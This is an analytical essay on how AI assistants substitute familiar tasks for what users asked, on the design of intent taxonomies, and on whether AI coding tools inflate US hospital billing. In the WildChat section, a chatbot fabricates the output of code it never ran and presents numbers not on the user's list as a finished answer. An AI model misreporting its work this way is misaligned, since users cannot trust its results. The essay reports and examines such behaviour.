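WildChat's clearest examples of one task replacing another come from programming conversations. O'Brien and colleagues started with 11,429 conversations that contained Python code, used language models to pick out likely cases, and then read 754 of them. In 450, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as open a web page or run a program. In 85 of those 450, the user treated it as a calculator.

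One user asked for 56^79 times 9206 and received a Python script. When the user asked what answer Python would give, the chatbot said it had no Python interpreter available. Another user in a similar position explained that they wanted "just a normal math question". This is funnelling to a different task, like the graph request answered with plotting code. O'Brien and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but they found that the chatbot was the one to bring up Python in 44 of the 85 conversations, typically when it offered code in place of the calculation.

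The user asked for a number and received a program. The model's limits explain this more simply than recasting does, though it looks like a good case of recasting because programming is such a familiar task for an assistant. The WildChat software gave the models no tools, and the answer to that multiplication is 143 digits long. A model that predicts text can't be relied on to get them all right. A script that would compute the answer is arguably the most helpful thing it could offer, especially with an explanation of why it didn't give the number itself.

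The lack of a calculator explains why the chatbot didn't give the exact number, but it explains less well why the chatbot offered Python instead. The chatbot could have said that the answer is about 1.2 × 10^142, which takes only a little work with logarithms. In another conversation, it refused to finish a probability calculation, saying it couldn't run the code. When the user told it to use a standard approximation, it worked out an answer of about 1.62%. So the chatbot could sometimes give an approximate answer, but it offered code first. Familiarity might explain that preference, though a model that considers exact answers better than rough ones would behave the same way.

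The figure of 44 out of 85 is very weak evidence of how often assistants do this, because O'Brien and colleagues included only conversations with Python code in them. If a user asked for a sum and simply got the answer, the conversation was not included. Somebody had to introduce Python in each of the 85 conversations, and about half the time it was the chatbot. Selecting conversations this way makes the switch to Python look more common than it is among calculation requests in general.

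Another rule has the opposite effect. O'Brien and colleagues didn't label a conversation if the user seemed content to receive Python code, because the user might have wanted a program from the start. This is sensible for a study of what users misunderstand, but it leaves out cases of recasting in which a user wanted a number, got a script and accepted it without comment. The labelled conversations therefore include too many complaints and refusals, and perhaps too few substitutions that users accepted silently.

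In some replies, the chatbot hid the problem by making up the result of running the code. One user supplied 11 numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script to find them and displayed its supposed output, two sets of four numbers that each add up to 389. One set contained a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list. A user who received only the script would know the work wasn't done, but this output looked like a finished answer, and the user could catch the error only by checking it against the list.

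The chatbot also said it couldn't do something in only 25.9% of the calculation conversations, compared with 62.9% of those involving images and other non-text output. This may be partly because a text chatbot can easily produce a number that looks right but can't fake a picture very well.

Giving the 85 calculation requests to an assistant that can run code could separate the explanations. If it replies with the numbers, the lack of a calculator probably explains most of the scripts. If it still gives the user scripts to run, there is another cause.

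### Who bears the cost

An assistant's mistake can waste a minute of a user's time or lead to a wrong decision, depending largely on whether the user catches it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined this with an extended version of WildChat that runs to mid-2025. They sampled about 1,000 conversations from each of 27 months. For their main analysis, they removed two unusual groups, one built on a viral prompt for an image generator and the other on a bot in a gaming chat, which left 20,969 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user handled the AI in each conversation, on four levels from minimal to high. The failure labels came from the two-stage method described above.

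| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |

Skilled users have more failures, but they also attempt harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also argue with the assistant, which makes their failures visible in the log.

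The percentages in the second row are shares of failures, and the two groups had very different numbers of failures, so the row doesn't show that unskilled users run into about four times as many invisible failures. The remaining failures in each column were mixed, meaning the user caught one problem and missed another. When mixed failures are counted along with invisible ones, the least skilled users let a problem pass in about 21% of their conversations, compared with about 26% for the most skilled. The groups differ far more in how often they caught problems. Skilled users reacted to at least one failure in about half of their conversations, while the least skilled did so in fewer than 4%.

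Skilled users spend time on corrections, as the software developers in Tang and colleagues' study did, and still miss some problems in their longer and harder conversations. The least skilled users lose little time but are much more likely to accept whatever the assistant gives them.

The ratings may not measure skill, though. Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency from the same conversations in which the failures occurred. Refining a request over several messages raised the rating, and accepting a reply passively lowered it. A user who objects to a bad reply therefore looks fluent and also makes the failure visible, so fluency ratings and visible failures are bound to be correlated to some extent. Each rating also applies to a conversation, not a person, so an expert who asks one quick question and leaves could receive the lowest rating.

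Potts and Sudhof tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that accounted for conversation length, task complexity and the number of fluent behaviours. Higher fluency was still associated with more success and more visible failures. Length and complexity are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but the model can't remove the overlap between objecting to a reply and being rated fluent. Testing users' skill separately, before they started chatting, would remove that overlap.

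O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence about whether users learn from failures they can see. They used scrambled internet addresses to link conversations that probably came from the same person. Users at 144 addresses expected the chatbot to read web pages, and 18% of them did so again in another conversation. For calculations, 9% of users at 77 addresses did so again. Requests for pictures and other non-text output came from 62 addresses, and none of those users made a second one. The chatbot also admitted that it couldn't help most often in response to these requests. Users may have learned from the admission and stopped asking, or they may have given up on the chatbot and gone elsewhere. The log would look the same in either case.

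Developers are also likely to hear more about some users' problems than others'. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. This should work well when users object. But if a user asks for a list, gets a rewrite and moves on without complaint, developers have no response to learn from. Those who rely on this signal would then have less reason to fix the failures that the least demanding users encounter.

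### Intention and familiarity

All of these studies use the conversation to infer what the user wanted. That works when someone types "don't rewrite it", but a labelling model has little evidence when the user writes only "thoughts?" under a draft. Its interpretation may be no better than the assistant's. It may even share the assistant's assumptions about what such users usually want, which would make a recast look like a success.

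One remedy is to ask people what they intend to do before they start. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, gave computer science students at two universities a chatbot for a four-month web development project. Before every conversation, the students picked their intention from a list or wrote their own. The researchers later labelled 135 conversations with the intention they thought best fitted the prompts, and noted where their label differed from the student's.

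That comparison can reveal when a prompt fails to express what its author wanted. A study of recasting would also need to compare the stated intention with the reply, and the intentions would have to be specific. "Debugging", one of the categories the students used, covers both a student who wants the bug fixed and one who wants to understand it, so an assistant that confused the two would appear to have done what was asked.

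Logs are even less informative about familiarity. The silent mismatch label records that the assistant served a different goal, but not which one. To see whether assistants lean towards common tasks, a researcher would have to record both the goal the user wanted and the goal the assistant served, then compare error rates in each direction. Suppose a log has 10,000 requests for rewrites and 1,000 requests for feedback, and the assistant confuses the two 2% of the time in either direction. Then 200 rewrite requests would get feedback and only 20 feedback requests would get rewrites. Judging by these counts, the assistant would seem to lean towards the rarer task, even though its error rates are equal. If it instead answered 10% of the feedback requests with rewrites, there would still be more errors towards feedback, 200 against 100, but the assistant would be five times as likely to err towards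 the common task.

Tasks that are common in conversation logs may not have been common in training. A researcher could count the task types in Olmo 3's public training data, but would first have to collect logs of people using Olmo 3 after stating what they wanted.

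## Category systems and the cases that do not fit

To count the types of task in a conversation log or a training set, someone must first write a list of types. A request for the objections that a draft fails to answer could count as editing on one list and as analysis on another. Scholars were studying how such lists affect cases that do not fit long before chatbots existed. Their work helps distinguish a list that researchers use to describe requests from one that affects how an assistant answers them.

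### What classification does to awkward cases

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) examine classifications from computer folders to the race laws of apartheid South Africa. They argue that people rarely notice the categories they use every day. Designers often present a political choice as purely technical. Forms, databases and offices then come to depend on it, and people eventually take it for granted.

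The question about race on US government forms is a good example. In October 1997 a federal directive allowed people to choose more than one category. Someone who fitted a single box could have filled in the old forms for years without noticing that they allowed only one answer, but people who identified as multiracial noticed, and some marched on Washington with their families over it. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the new option because they expected it to blur distinctions that mattered for policy. Allowing several labels therefore helps people who fit two boxes but can weaken counts that others rely on.

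Items that fit nowhere else go into a residual category, such as "other" or "none of the above". Bowker and Star found seven such categories on one of their own computers, including folders called "misc.", "misc. correspondence" and "to do". Nobody could tell from the name "misc." what the folder contains, or whether half of it concerns one subject that deserves its own folder.

A residual category can also grow for reasons unrelated to its contents. For *Analyzing and Characterizing User Intent in Information-seeking Conversations*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2018) paid workers to label 10,020 messages from Microsoft's support forum using 12 types. The two rarest were "junk" and "others". When the researchers later studied how conversations unfolded, they dropped the label for greetings and thanks, and marked any message that had no other label as junk. This suited their analysis, but it put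 a simple thank-you in the same class as a message made up of emojis.

The harm is greatest when an institution acts on a category that doesn't fit the person. Bowker and Star call the resulting strain torque, because the person's classification and life pull in different directions and twist each other. Their main example is apartheid, under which a person's official race determined where they could live and work. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a white mother and a father classified as coloured, the legal term for people of mixed race. Officials classified Wilkinson first as white and then as coloured, and changed his classification twice more as he married women of different races and moved between neighbourhoods. At fifty, he crossed the official race lines for the fifth time when officials reclassified him and his wife, Farina, as coloured, which allowed the couple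 to live with their children.

Different laws could also classify the same person differently. A child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area under one law, then have to leave home at sixteen after receiving an identity card under another. A few people used these contradictions to their advantage. One trader whom officials would normally have classified as coloured reportedly asked to be recorded as African so that he could keep his business in an African area.

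Nothing that happens to a request for feedback on an opinion piece compares with this, and the user can always rephrase it or close the window. The narrow parallel is that an institution acting on the recorded category, without looking at the circumstances behind it, will treat some people wrongly even if every clerk follows the rules.

### Questions that people reshape themselves

A request can change before any assistant sees it. Robert Taylor, an American information scientist, described how this happens in libraries in a 1968 article, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, which drew on interviews with librarians. He distinguished four stages of a question. A person first has only a vague sense that something is missing, then forms a rambling description of it in their mind, and later a clear statement. The fourth stage is the question they put to the library, which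 Taylor called the compromised need because the person has adjusted the question to what the library seems able to supply. A good librarian works backwards from it by asking what the person wants the information for and what kind of answer would help.

Suppose the writer of the bus draft has learned that chatbots are good at polishing prose. She wants to know which objections she missed, but she types "improve this" and hopes the editing will reveal them. She has already recast the request herself, so an assistant that rewrites the draft is not recasting anything. The log would look like a success, and anyone counting requests would count hers as demand for editing.

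If many users do this, familiar tasks appear in logs more often than people want them. A developer who trained on those logs would then strengthen the skill that led users to ask this way. Nobody knows how often users do this, because logs rarely come with a separate record of what people wanted, like the one in Wittig and colleagues' study.

Kilian and Elsweiler (2026), in *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, similarly object that lists built from logs rely on queries that rarely include the task behind them. They instead interviewed information desk clerks, who hear the task as well as the question. The eight women, who worked at Munich Airport, had more than 120 years of experience between them and recalled 720 questions, which Kilian and Elsweiler sorted into 20 main categories. The clerks' accounts showed, for example, that some travellers who ask "Where is …?" want the name of a location,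 while others use the same words to ask for directions.

An outside assessor sorted 147 of the questions into one category each and agreed well with the researchers (κ = 0.84). But the method has gaps. The clerks worked from memory in interviews from the winter of 2016–17. The researchers also left out requests for a service, such as cancelling a hotel booking. Users now make such requests to AI agents.

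### A dispute over labelled messages

Software can also make people do the sorting. The Coordinator, an email program from the 1980s, grew out of work by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister. The sender chose a type for each message, such as request or offer. The program showed the recipient a menu of suitable replies, such as promise, decline or counter-offer, and kept track of what people had promised. The design came from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions. For example, someone who writes "I'll send it by Friday" is making a promise as well as describing the future.

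The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the design in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994). She argued that people often work out what a remark amounts to as the conversation goes on, so software that makes them declare it in advance misrepresents how they communicate. A manager who writes "it would be good to have the figures by Friday" may want to leave open whether this is an order. Suchman's larger objection was that the software served an agenda of discipline and control, because whoever chooses the categories decides which differences count, and a record of labelled promises gives managers a new way to hold staff to account.

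Winograd replied that large organisations can't rely on unspoken understanding. People who work far apart and don't share a background need an explicit way to establish who has agreed to do what. A missed deadline causes more trouble if nobody can tell whether anyone had accepted it. For Winograd, the question was how to design such structures well, with help from the people who would use them, rather than whether to have any.

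Each argument is strongest in a different setting. Two colleagues who share an office lose some useful vagueness if they have to label every message, while a team spread over several countries may gain more from clear commitments than it loses. Neither essay measured how often either happens, so we can't settle the dispute by comparing frequencies.

Users of an AI assistant type whatever they like, so Suchman's complaint about forced declarations mostly no longer applies. But if the company labels the message later, the user neither chooses the category nor finds out what it was, which makes her question about who controls the categories more pressing. In the Coordinator, the sender could at least see that a label fitted badly, and the reply menu had a free-form option for anything that matched no type. Winograd's defence is also somewhat weaker here, since a hidden label can't help the user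 and the assistant coordinate.

### How researchers build intent taxonomies

An intent taxonomy is a fixed list of categories that researchers use to label what users want. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) presents one called TUNA, which has 57 types of request in six broad modes, such as information seeking and content creation. To build it, three researchers read 899 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and grouped what users asked for. They then added some types from earlier research that had rarely come up in the conversations. One author then applied TUNA to 294 new conversations, allowing several labels per message, and was able to label all 1,247 user messages.

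The residual is zero partly because the researchers required broad coverage before finishing the list and created types for messages that would otherwise fit nowhere: "uninterpretable", "abandoned" and "self-talk". In a separate exercise, the same author labelled the topic of each conversation, and 27 of the 294 (9%) ended up as some kind of "unknown".

A complete list of categories can still produce inconsistent labels. The paper labels one request for a simple piece of malware as functional content and a nearly identical one as creative content. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that "Show me data analysis with pandas", which refers to a Python tool, could be a request for code, instructions or an example. The paper reports no test of whether a second person would have labelled the new conversations the same way.

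The bus question would probably count as a request for an evaluative judgment or for error identification. "Don't rewrite it" is harder to label. The nearest type is a stylistic constraint, which covers things like tone, format and length, but the user was ruling out a whole task. A researcher could therefore label her message fully by TUNA's standards and still not record that she had ruled out a rewrite, which is why a rewrite would count as recasting her request.

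In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. They merged a list of categories that a language model derived from WildChat with one that product managers supplied. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, each chosen at random from a different conversation. Information inquiry and content refinement, which is mainly editing, accounted for almost 60% of them. About 8%, or roughly 14,000 prompts, were ambiguous or fitted no category. To protect users' privacy, no person could read the conversations, so the researchers could not check what these prompts had in common by reading them.

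The reported shares add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that each prompt received a single top-level label. In a separate analysis of 105,000 conversations, the researchers used the US Labor Department's list of work activities and allowed several per conversation. The model assigned an average of 1.68 activities to the user's goals, so a single label would often have left something out. This analysis also lost unusual cases, because Counts and colleagues dropped every activity with a share below 0.05% to avoid false detections. Only 169 of the 332 activities on the list remained.

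The second analysis also provides rare evidence on recasting, because the model labelled the user's goals and Copilot's actions separately. Editing made up 22% of user goals but only 16% of Copilot's actions. If Copilot often turned other requests into editing, the second figure should be higher than the first, other things being equal. However, Copilot performed an average of 3.26 activities per conversation, and the researchers divided each conversation's weight among them, which lowers the share of any one activity. The model also had to infer the user's goals from the conversation, and a polished draft might have led it to label polishing as the goal. The figures are therefore only weak evidence against frequent recasting into editing.

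Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, used language models to propose and merge topics, then refined the results by hand into a list of 25. Drawing on earlier research, they wrote two more lists themselves, one of what users want to achieve and one of the forms of answer they expect. Each list has eight broad categories containing 29 named types in total. Each category also has an "Others" type, and a ninth "Others" covers anything that fits none of the categories. A request classed as "Others" within the guidance category is easier to interpret than one in a single catch-all, because a researcher knows its general area.

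A language model gave each text between one and three labels on each list, in order of relevance. If a text has K labels, their weights follow the ratio

K : (K − 1) : … : 1

and add up to 1. With two labels, the first counts for two-thirds and the second for one-third. If a model labelled the bus question as an evaluation first and a rewrite second, the rewrite would therefore still add a third of a request to the apparent demand for rewriting, even though the user had ruled it out.

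On the list of topics, 4,085 of 46,346 texts (8.8%) fell into "Others", and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. This share is close to the Copilot figure but measures something different, because most of the texts were news stories or paragraphs from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Only about one in seven of the remaining texts was a question to an AI system. "Others" also combined climate texts that fitted no topic with texts that weren't about the climate at all. On the list of intents, the researchers assigned all 18,889 IPCC paragraphs to "Others", which is sensible because report paragraphs aren't requests. The overall share of texts in "Others" on that list would therefore depend mostly on how many reports they had included.

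| | Shelby and colleagues | Counts and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the categories | Researchers, from conversations and earlier studies | A language model and product managers | Researchers, with language models proposing topics |
| Labels allowed | Several per message | Apparently one broad category per prompt | One to three, in order of relevance |
| Residual | None of 1,247 messages, because leftovers have their own types | About 8% of prompts | 8.8% of texts, for topic |

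A small residual category is weak evidence that a taxonomy fits its users well, because a researcher can shrink it by adding types for leftovers or by pushing doubtful cases into the nearest named category. The second approach is worse for studying recasting, because it makes unusual requests look like common ones before anyone has examined the assistant's reply.

All three taxonomies also rely partly on WildChat, so agreement between them is less reassuring than if they had separate sources. If WildChat's users rarely made a certain kind of request, all three could lack a good category for it. The product managers might have filled some of those gaps, though they presumably thought first of the tasks their product was meant to do.

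### When a taxonomy starts to direct answers

A taxonomy used for analysis does not by itself change an assistant's answers. Counts and colleagues labelled conversations that had already taken place, so even a badly chosen label couldn't have changed what Copilot wrote. Categories can affect answers only if somebody uses them to build, test or run an assistant.

Governments have used categories this way before. According to Bowker and Star, South African officials based the first apartheid race register on the boxes ticked in the 1951 census. As a result, answers to a population survey came to determine where families could live.

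Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's training examples by topic, using a list that described what people ask ChatGPT. This affected what the model learned from, but they removed so little data that any effect on unusual requests was probably small.

Shelby and colleagues suggest using common sequences of requests as templates for training and test data, and Liu and colleagues recommend using their findings to guide the mix of training data for climate models. If a developer wrote 10,000 training examples in proportion to the Copilot categories, about 800 should represent "ambiguous or other" prompts, but that label doesn't describe a specific task. The developer would probably drop those 800 or divide them among the named categories. Either way, the training mix would contain a smaller share of unusual requests than real use does.

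A model may answer well even with fewer examples of a task, since models can apply what they learn from one task to another. A good taxonomy could even reduce recasting. If it had a category for finding gaps in an argument, a developer might notice that the training data contained hardly any examples of that task.

The proportions can also be misleading because they change as users learn. In a separate Copilot sample from June to September 2025, content refinement rose from less than 22% of prompts to 28.5%, while information inquiry fell from 38% to 33%. Counts and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were using the assistant for more substantial work. The same shift would appear if users had discovered that Copilot edits well and had started to put their requests in those terms, as Taylor's library users did. A developer would be right to add more editing examples if people were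 doing more substantial work, but this might make the problem worse if they were fitting their requests to Copilot.

Benchmarks can influence development too, because developers use scores to decide which model to release. Liu and colleagues compared people's questions about the climate with those in ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Up to 60% of the benchmark questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users' questions. Real users more often wanted advice or help with practical writing. A developer who relied on this benchmark would learn little about how well a model gives advice.

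That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the labels for facts and reasoning overlap. A benchmark question about how the greenhouse effect of low Arctic clouds contributes to the Earth's energy budget counts as fact lookup, while one about how a change in conditions would affect the number of droplets in a cloud counts as reasoning. Agreement among human annotators on intent was only fair to good (average κ = 0.656). The study also compared only questions, not answers, so it can't show that any assistant responds to a request for advice with a list of facts.

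Leaving the residual out of a benchmark can also hide a decline on unusual requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 92% of requests fit a named category and 8% don't. A new model raises the success rate on the first group from 80% to 85% but lowers it on the second from 60% to 40%. A benchmark limited to named categories would show a gain of five points. Even one that included all requests in proportion would show a gain of three, from 78.4% to 81.4%. The developer would see the loss on unusual requests only by scoring the residual separately, which is one reason to monitor it.

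A router like the one in GPT-5 has the most direct effect on an answer, because it determines which model writes it. Suppose the router sends 10% of unusual requests to the wrong model, which recasts 8% of them, when the right model would have recast 2%. Routing errors would then raise the recasting rate for unusual requests by 0.6 percentage points. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why routing matters much only when the router often errs and the models differ widely.

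The risk would be much greater in a system that replaced the user's message with a standard instruction for its category, such as "improve the following text", because the model would never receive the words "don't rewrite it".

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is too general to provide numbers for this calculation. The system card named the type of conversation as one influence on the router, but did not list the types or explain what happened to a request that matched none of them. According to the card, OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The card also predates newer assistants, so it can't show how they sort requests.

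Those signals could correct some routing mistakes, for example when a user gets an unwanted rewrite and switches to another model. But a user who asked about objections and accepted a list of stylistic weaknesses may even rate the reply highly, which would train the router to repeat the mistake.

Interfaces can also present categories to users. Shelby and colleagues propose dedicated controls or suggestions for frequent types of request, and point out that buttons for regenerating or rating a reply already work this way. A button marked "Improve my draft" would save typing for the many people who want that. Someone who wants to know which objections their draft has missed might also press it, even though it may not give them that answer. But users can see the category on a button and choose not to use it, which they can't do with a hidden label.

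People may adopt official categories they don't believe in, especially if others in their organisation depend on those categories. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly use the terms of the standard American diagnostic handbook with each other and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in its categories.

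## Medical billing codes and the effect of paying by category

A diagnosis can change how much an American hospital is paid. For most admissions, the hospital receives a fixed sum that depends on the type of case. Staff turn the patient's record into standard codes, which place the admission in a diagnosis-related group, or DRG. Many of these groups have tiers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that recording a secondary diagnosis can move an admission into a higher tier, which pays more because patients with complications usually need more care. Doctors bill office visits on a similar scale, with levels that rise with the difficulty of the decisions or the time spent.

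Upcoding means recording a patient or visit under a better-paid code than the facts support. Coding intensity is how severe or complex the recorded codes are on average, whether or not they are accurate. An insurer can measure coding intensity from the bills it receives, but finding upcoding requires comparing the codes with patients' charts.

### A borderline patient and two prices

Suppose, with invented prices, that a hospital earns $8,000 for a birth under the basic code and $11,000 if the mother also has anaemia from blood loss. Out of 1,000 mothers, 850 clearly don't have it, 50 clearly do, and 100 have a blood count close to the threshold. A coder with no stake in the price might record anaemia in half of the borderline cases, for a total of 100. If the higher price leads the hospital to record it in 90 of the borderline cases, the total rises to 140 and the hospital earns another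 $120,000. The mothers get the same care, and somebody could defend each of the 40 extra diagnoses by pointing to the blood count in the chart.

Occasional checks don't change this much. Say the insurer rejects one borderline claim in ten, pays the basic price for it and charges a $1,000 penalty. The expected gain from choosing the higher code is then

0.9 × $3,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $2,600

The lower code would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded $27,000. Real hospitals also have to consider fraud law. A doctor who fears a fraud accusation may pick the lower code even when the higher one is correct, so a later rise in the use of higher codes can be a correction of earlier undercoding.

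In 1981 the physician Donald Simborg warned in the New England Journal of Medicine about "DRG creep", a shift in the cases a hospital reports towards better-paid diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, did not begin paying hospitals by DRG until 1983.

### What happened when prices changed

A hospital that reports more severe cases may have sicker patients. To rule that out, an economist needs prices to change for a reason unrelated to the patients, as Medicare's did in 1988. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* explains that 40% of DRG codes came in pairs. The higher-priced code covered patients who were 70 or over or had complications, and the lower-priced code covered younger patients without complications. That year, Medicare dropped age from the definitions. Older patients without complications moved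 to the lower-priced code, the patients who remained in the higher-priced code cost more to treat on average, and Medicare adjusted the prices to match.

In a hypothetical example, patients with complications cost $10,000 to treat and others cost $6,000. If the higher-paying code covers equal numbers of both, its average cost is $8,000. Removing the older patients without complications raises that average to $10,000. When payment follows average cost, the extra payment for recording a complication doubles from $2,000 to $4,000, although no patient costs more to treat.

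*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) studied a reform that caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. It found that hospitals responded mainly by upcoding patients to the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most, and that for-profit hospitals did this especially often. It found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses, or gave them more intensive or better care.

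Insurers face a similar incentive. The government pays private Medicare plans more for members with higher risk scores, which depend on recorded diagnoses, because a flat payment would encourage plans to avoid sick people. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that members of private plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals.

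They couldn't just compare the two groups, because healthier or sicker people might prefer private plans. Instead, Geruso and Layton looked at how scores changed across all seniors as private plans gained market share:

average score = (1 − m) × score in traditional Medicare + m × score in private plans

Here m is the share of seniors in private plans. If a score depended only on the person's health, switching plans wouldn't change the average score. If the same people score 10% higher in private plans, a rise in m from 20% to 30% raises the average by about 1%.

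Some of the extra diagnoses in private plans are probably real, because doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to write down every chronic condition. Geruso and Layton call the 6% to 16% gap upcoding, but strictly speaking it is a difference in coding intensity.

The gap also depended on ownership ties between insurers and doctors. Insurers want more diagnoses but rely on doctors to record them, and a doctor who doesn't share in the proceeds may not bother. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports the highest scores at the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by physicians. It also quotes Geruso's suggestion that payment formulas should give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

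### The insurers' case against AI coding

Hospitals now use two kinds of AI tool that can affect billing codes. An AI scribe listens to the appointment and drafts the medical note. A coding tool searches the notes and test results and proposes codes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, argues that these tools are inflating hospital bills. Its members pay those bills, so they have a financial interest in the issue.

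Wennberg and colleagues wrote the federation's first report on this, in March 2026. They analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 at Blue Cross insurers with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and they attribute roughly a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

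This increase is hard to attribute to AI. The report grouped hospitals by how fast their coding had grown, not by whether they used AI, so the fast-growing group would have outpaced the rest with or without it. These hospitals also started from a lower level. Their share of complex admissions had already risen by 3.5 points by early 2023, before AI was likely to have had much effect, according to the report. Older studies cited in the report found similar increases from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, when humans did most of the coding.

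The best evidence in the report concerns anaemia after childbirth. Severe cases often need a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims, so the researchers could compare the diagnosis with a treatment:

| Share of maternity admissions | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, hospitals where its use grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
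| Anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

(The first column is the second quarter of 2022, where the data begin.)

At the fast-growing hospitals, the number of anaemia codes per transfusion rose from about five to ten. But the other hospitals recorded about seven, so it is normal to code anaemia without a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also started out coding anaemia at about half the others' rate. Nearly half of their increase brought them level with the others, which looks like catching up on missed diagnoses. The rest of the increase, from 7.9% to 12.3%, is harder to explain that way.

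One insurer went further and checked the charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The share of the system's maternity admissions with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The insurer and its obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, true anaemia affected at most 4.7% of the system's maternity admissions. Hospital staff might therefore have missed a few cases in 2022, but by those criteria most of the increase was upcoding.

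This is the only direct evidence of upcoding in the report, and it comes from one system that the insurer picked because its numbers were extreme. The report omits the number of charts, the criteria and whether the system used AI. The insurer that ran the audit would also save money if the codes proved wrong. An independent review of a random sample would be much more convincing, though only very lenient criteria would make the 20% figure acceptable.

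### Where the dollar figures come from

News coverage of the dispute has used several large totals from different documents. The federation published a web summary alongside the March report, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, and then published a second analysis in September. Niasse (2026) covered the second analysis for Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*.

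| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | Wennberg and colleagues | Anaemia codes in maternity care, over the study period |
| $663 million | Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Inpatient spending that "may be tied" to AI coding tools |
| $1.67 billion | Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Outpatient spending that "may be linked" to more aggressive coding |
| $942 million | Second analysis, covered by Niasse | Extra inpatient costs from more complex cases in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

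The two middle figures appear in the summary but not in the report, and the summary doesn't explain how they were calculated. It also gives the $22 million as the amount "in one year", whereas the report gives it as the total for the whole study. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, the middle figures became about $2.3 billion that "can be tied to" more aggressive practices enabled by AI, although the original wording about outpatient spending didn't mention AI.

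The $942 million is an estimate of the cost of more complex coding, whatever its cause. About $653 million of it came from secondary conditions. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and those of excess acid in the body rose 33%. As in the maternity data, diagnoses of anaemia rose but transfusions did not. Spread over more than 100 million members, the total comes to under $10 each for the two years.

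The federation's staff make more cautious claims than those in the headlines. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role", according to a second-hand account of the interview in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Razia Hashmi, the federation's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that some of the coding may be correct but thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

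### Studies of hospitals that adopted scribes

For *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, Trilliant Health, a company that sells healthcare market data, chose six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points for new patients and by 7.4 to 11.8 points for established ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

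The study has no comparison group, and most of its seven years came before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, with less emphasis on the patient's history and examination and more on medical decisions or total time. Trilliant's earlier research found that, in physician offices generally, the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That covers one code instead of two, so it isn't a proper control, but it suggests that a good part of the increase would have happened without scribes.

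Trilliant thinks the scribes probably revealed years of under-coding. It considers fraud unlikely because so many unrelated systems moved in the same direction, and fraud on that scale would require a conspiracy. This argument is weak because hospitals that respond to the same prices can move together without coordinating, as they did after 1988. Nobody has to lie either, if each borderline visit is coded at the higher level for a reason the doctor finds acceptable.

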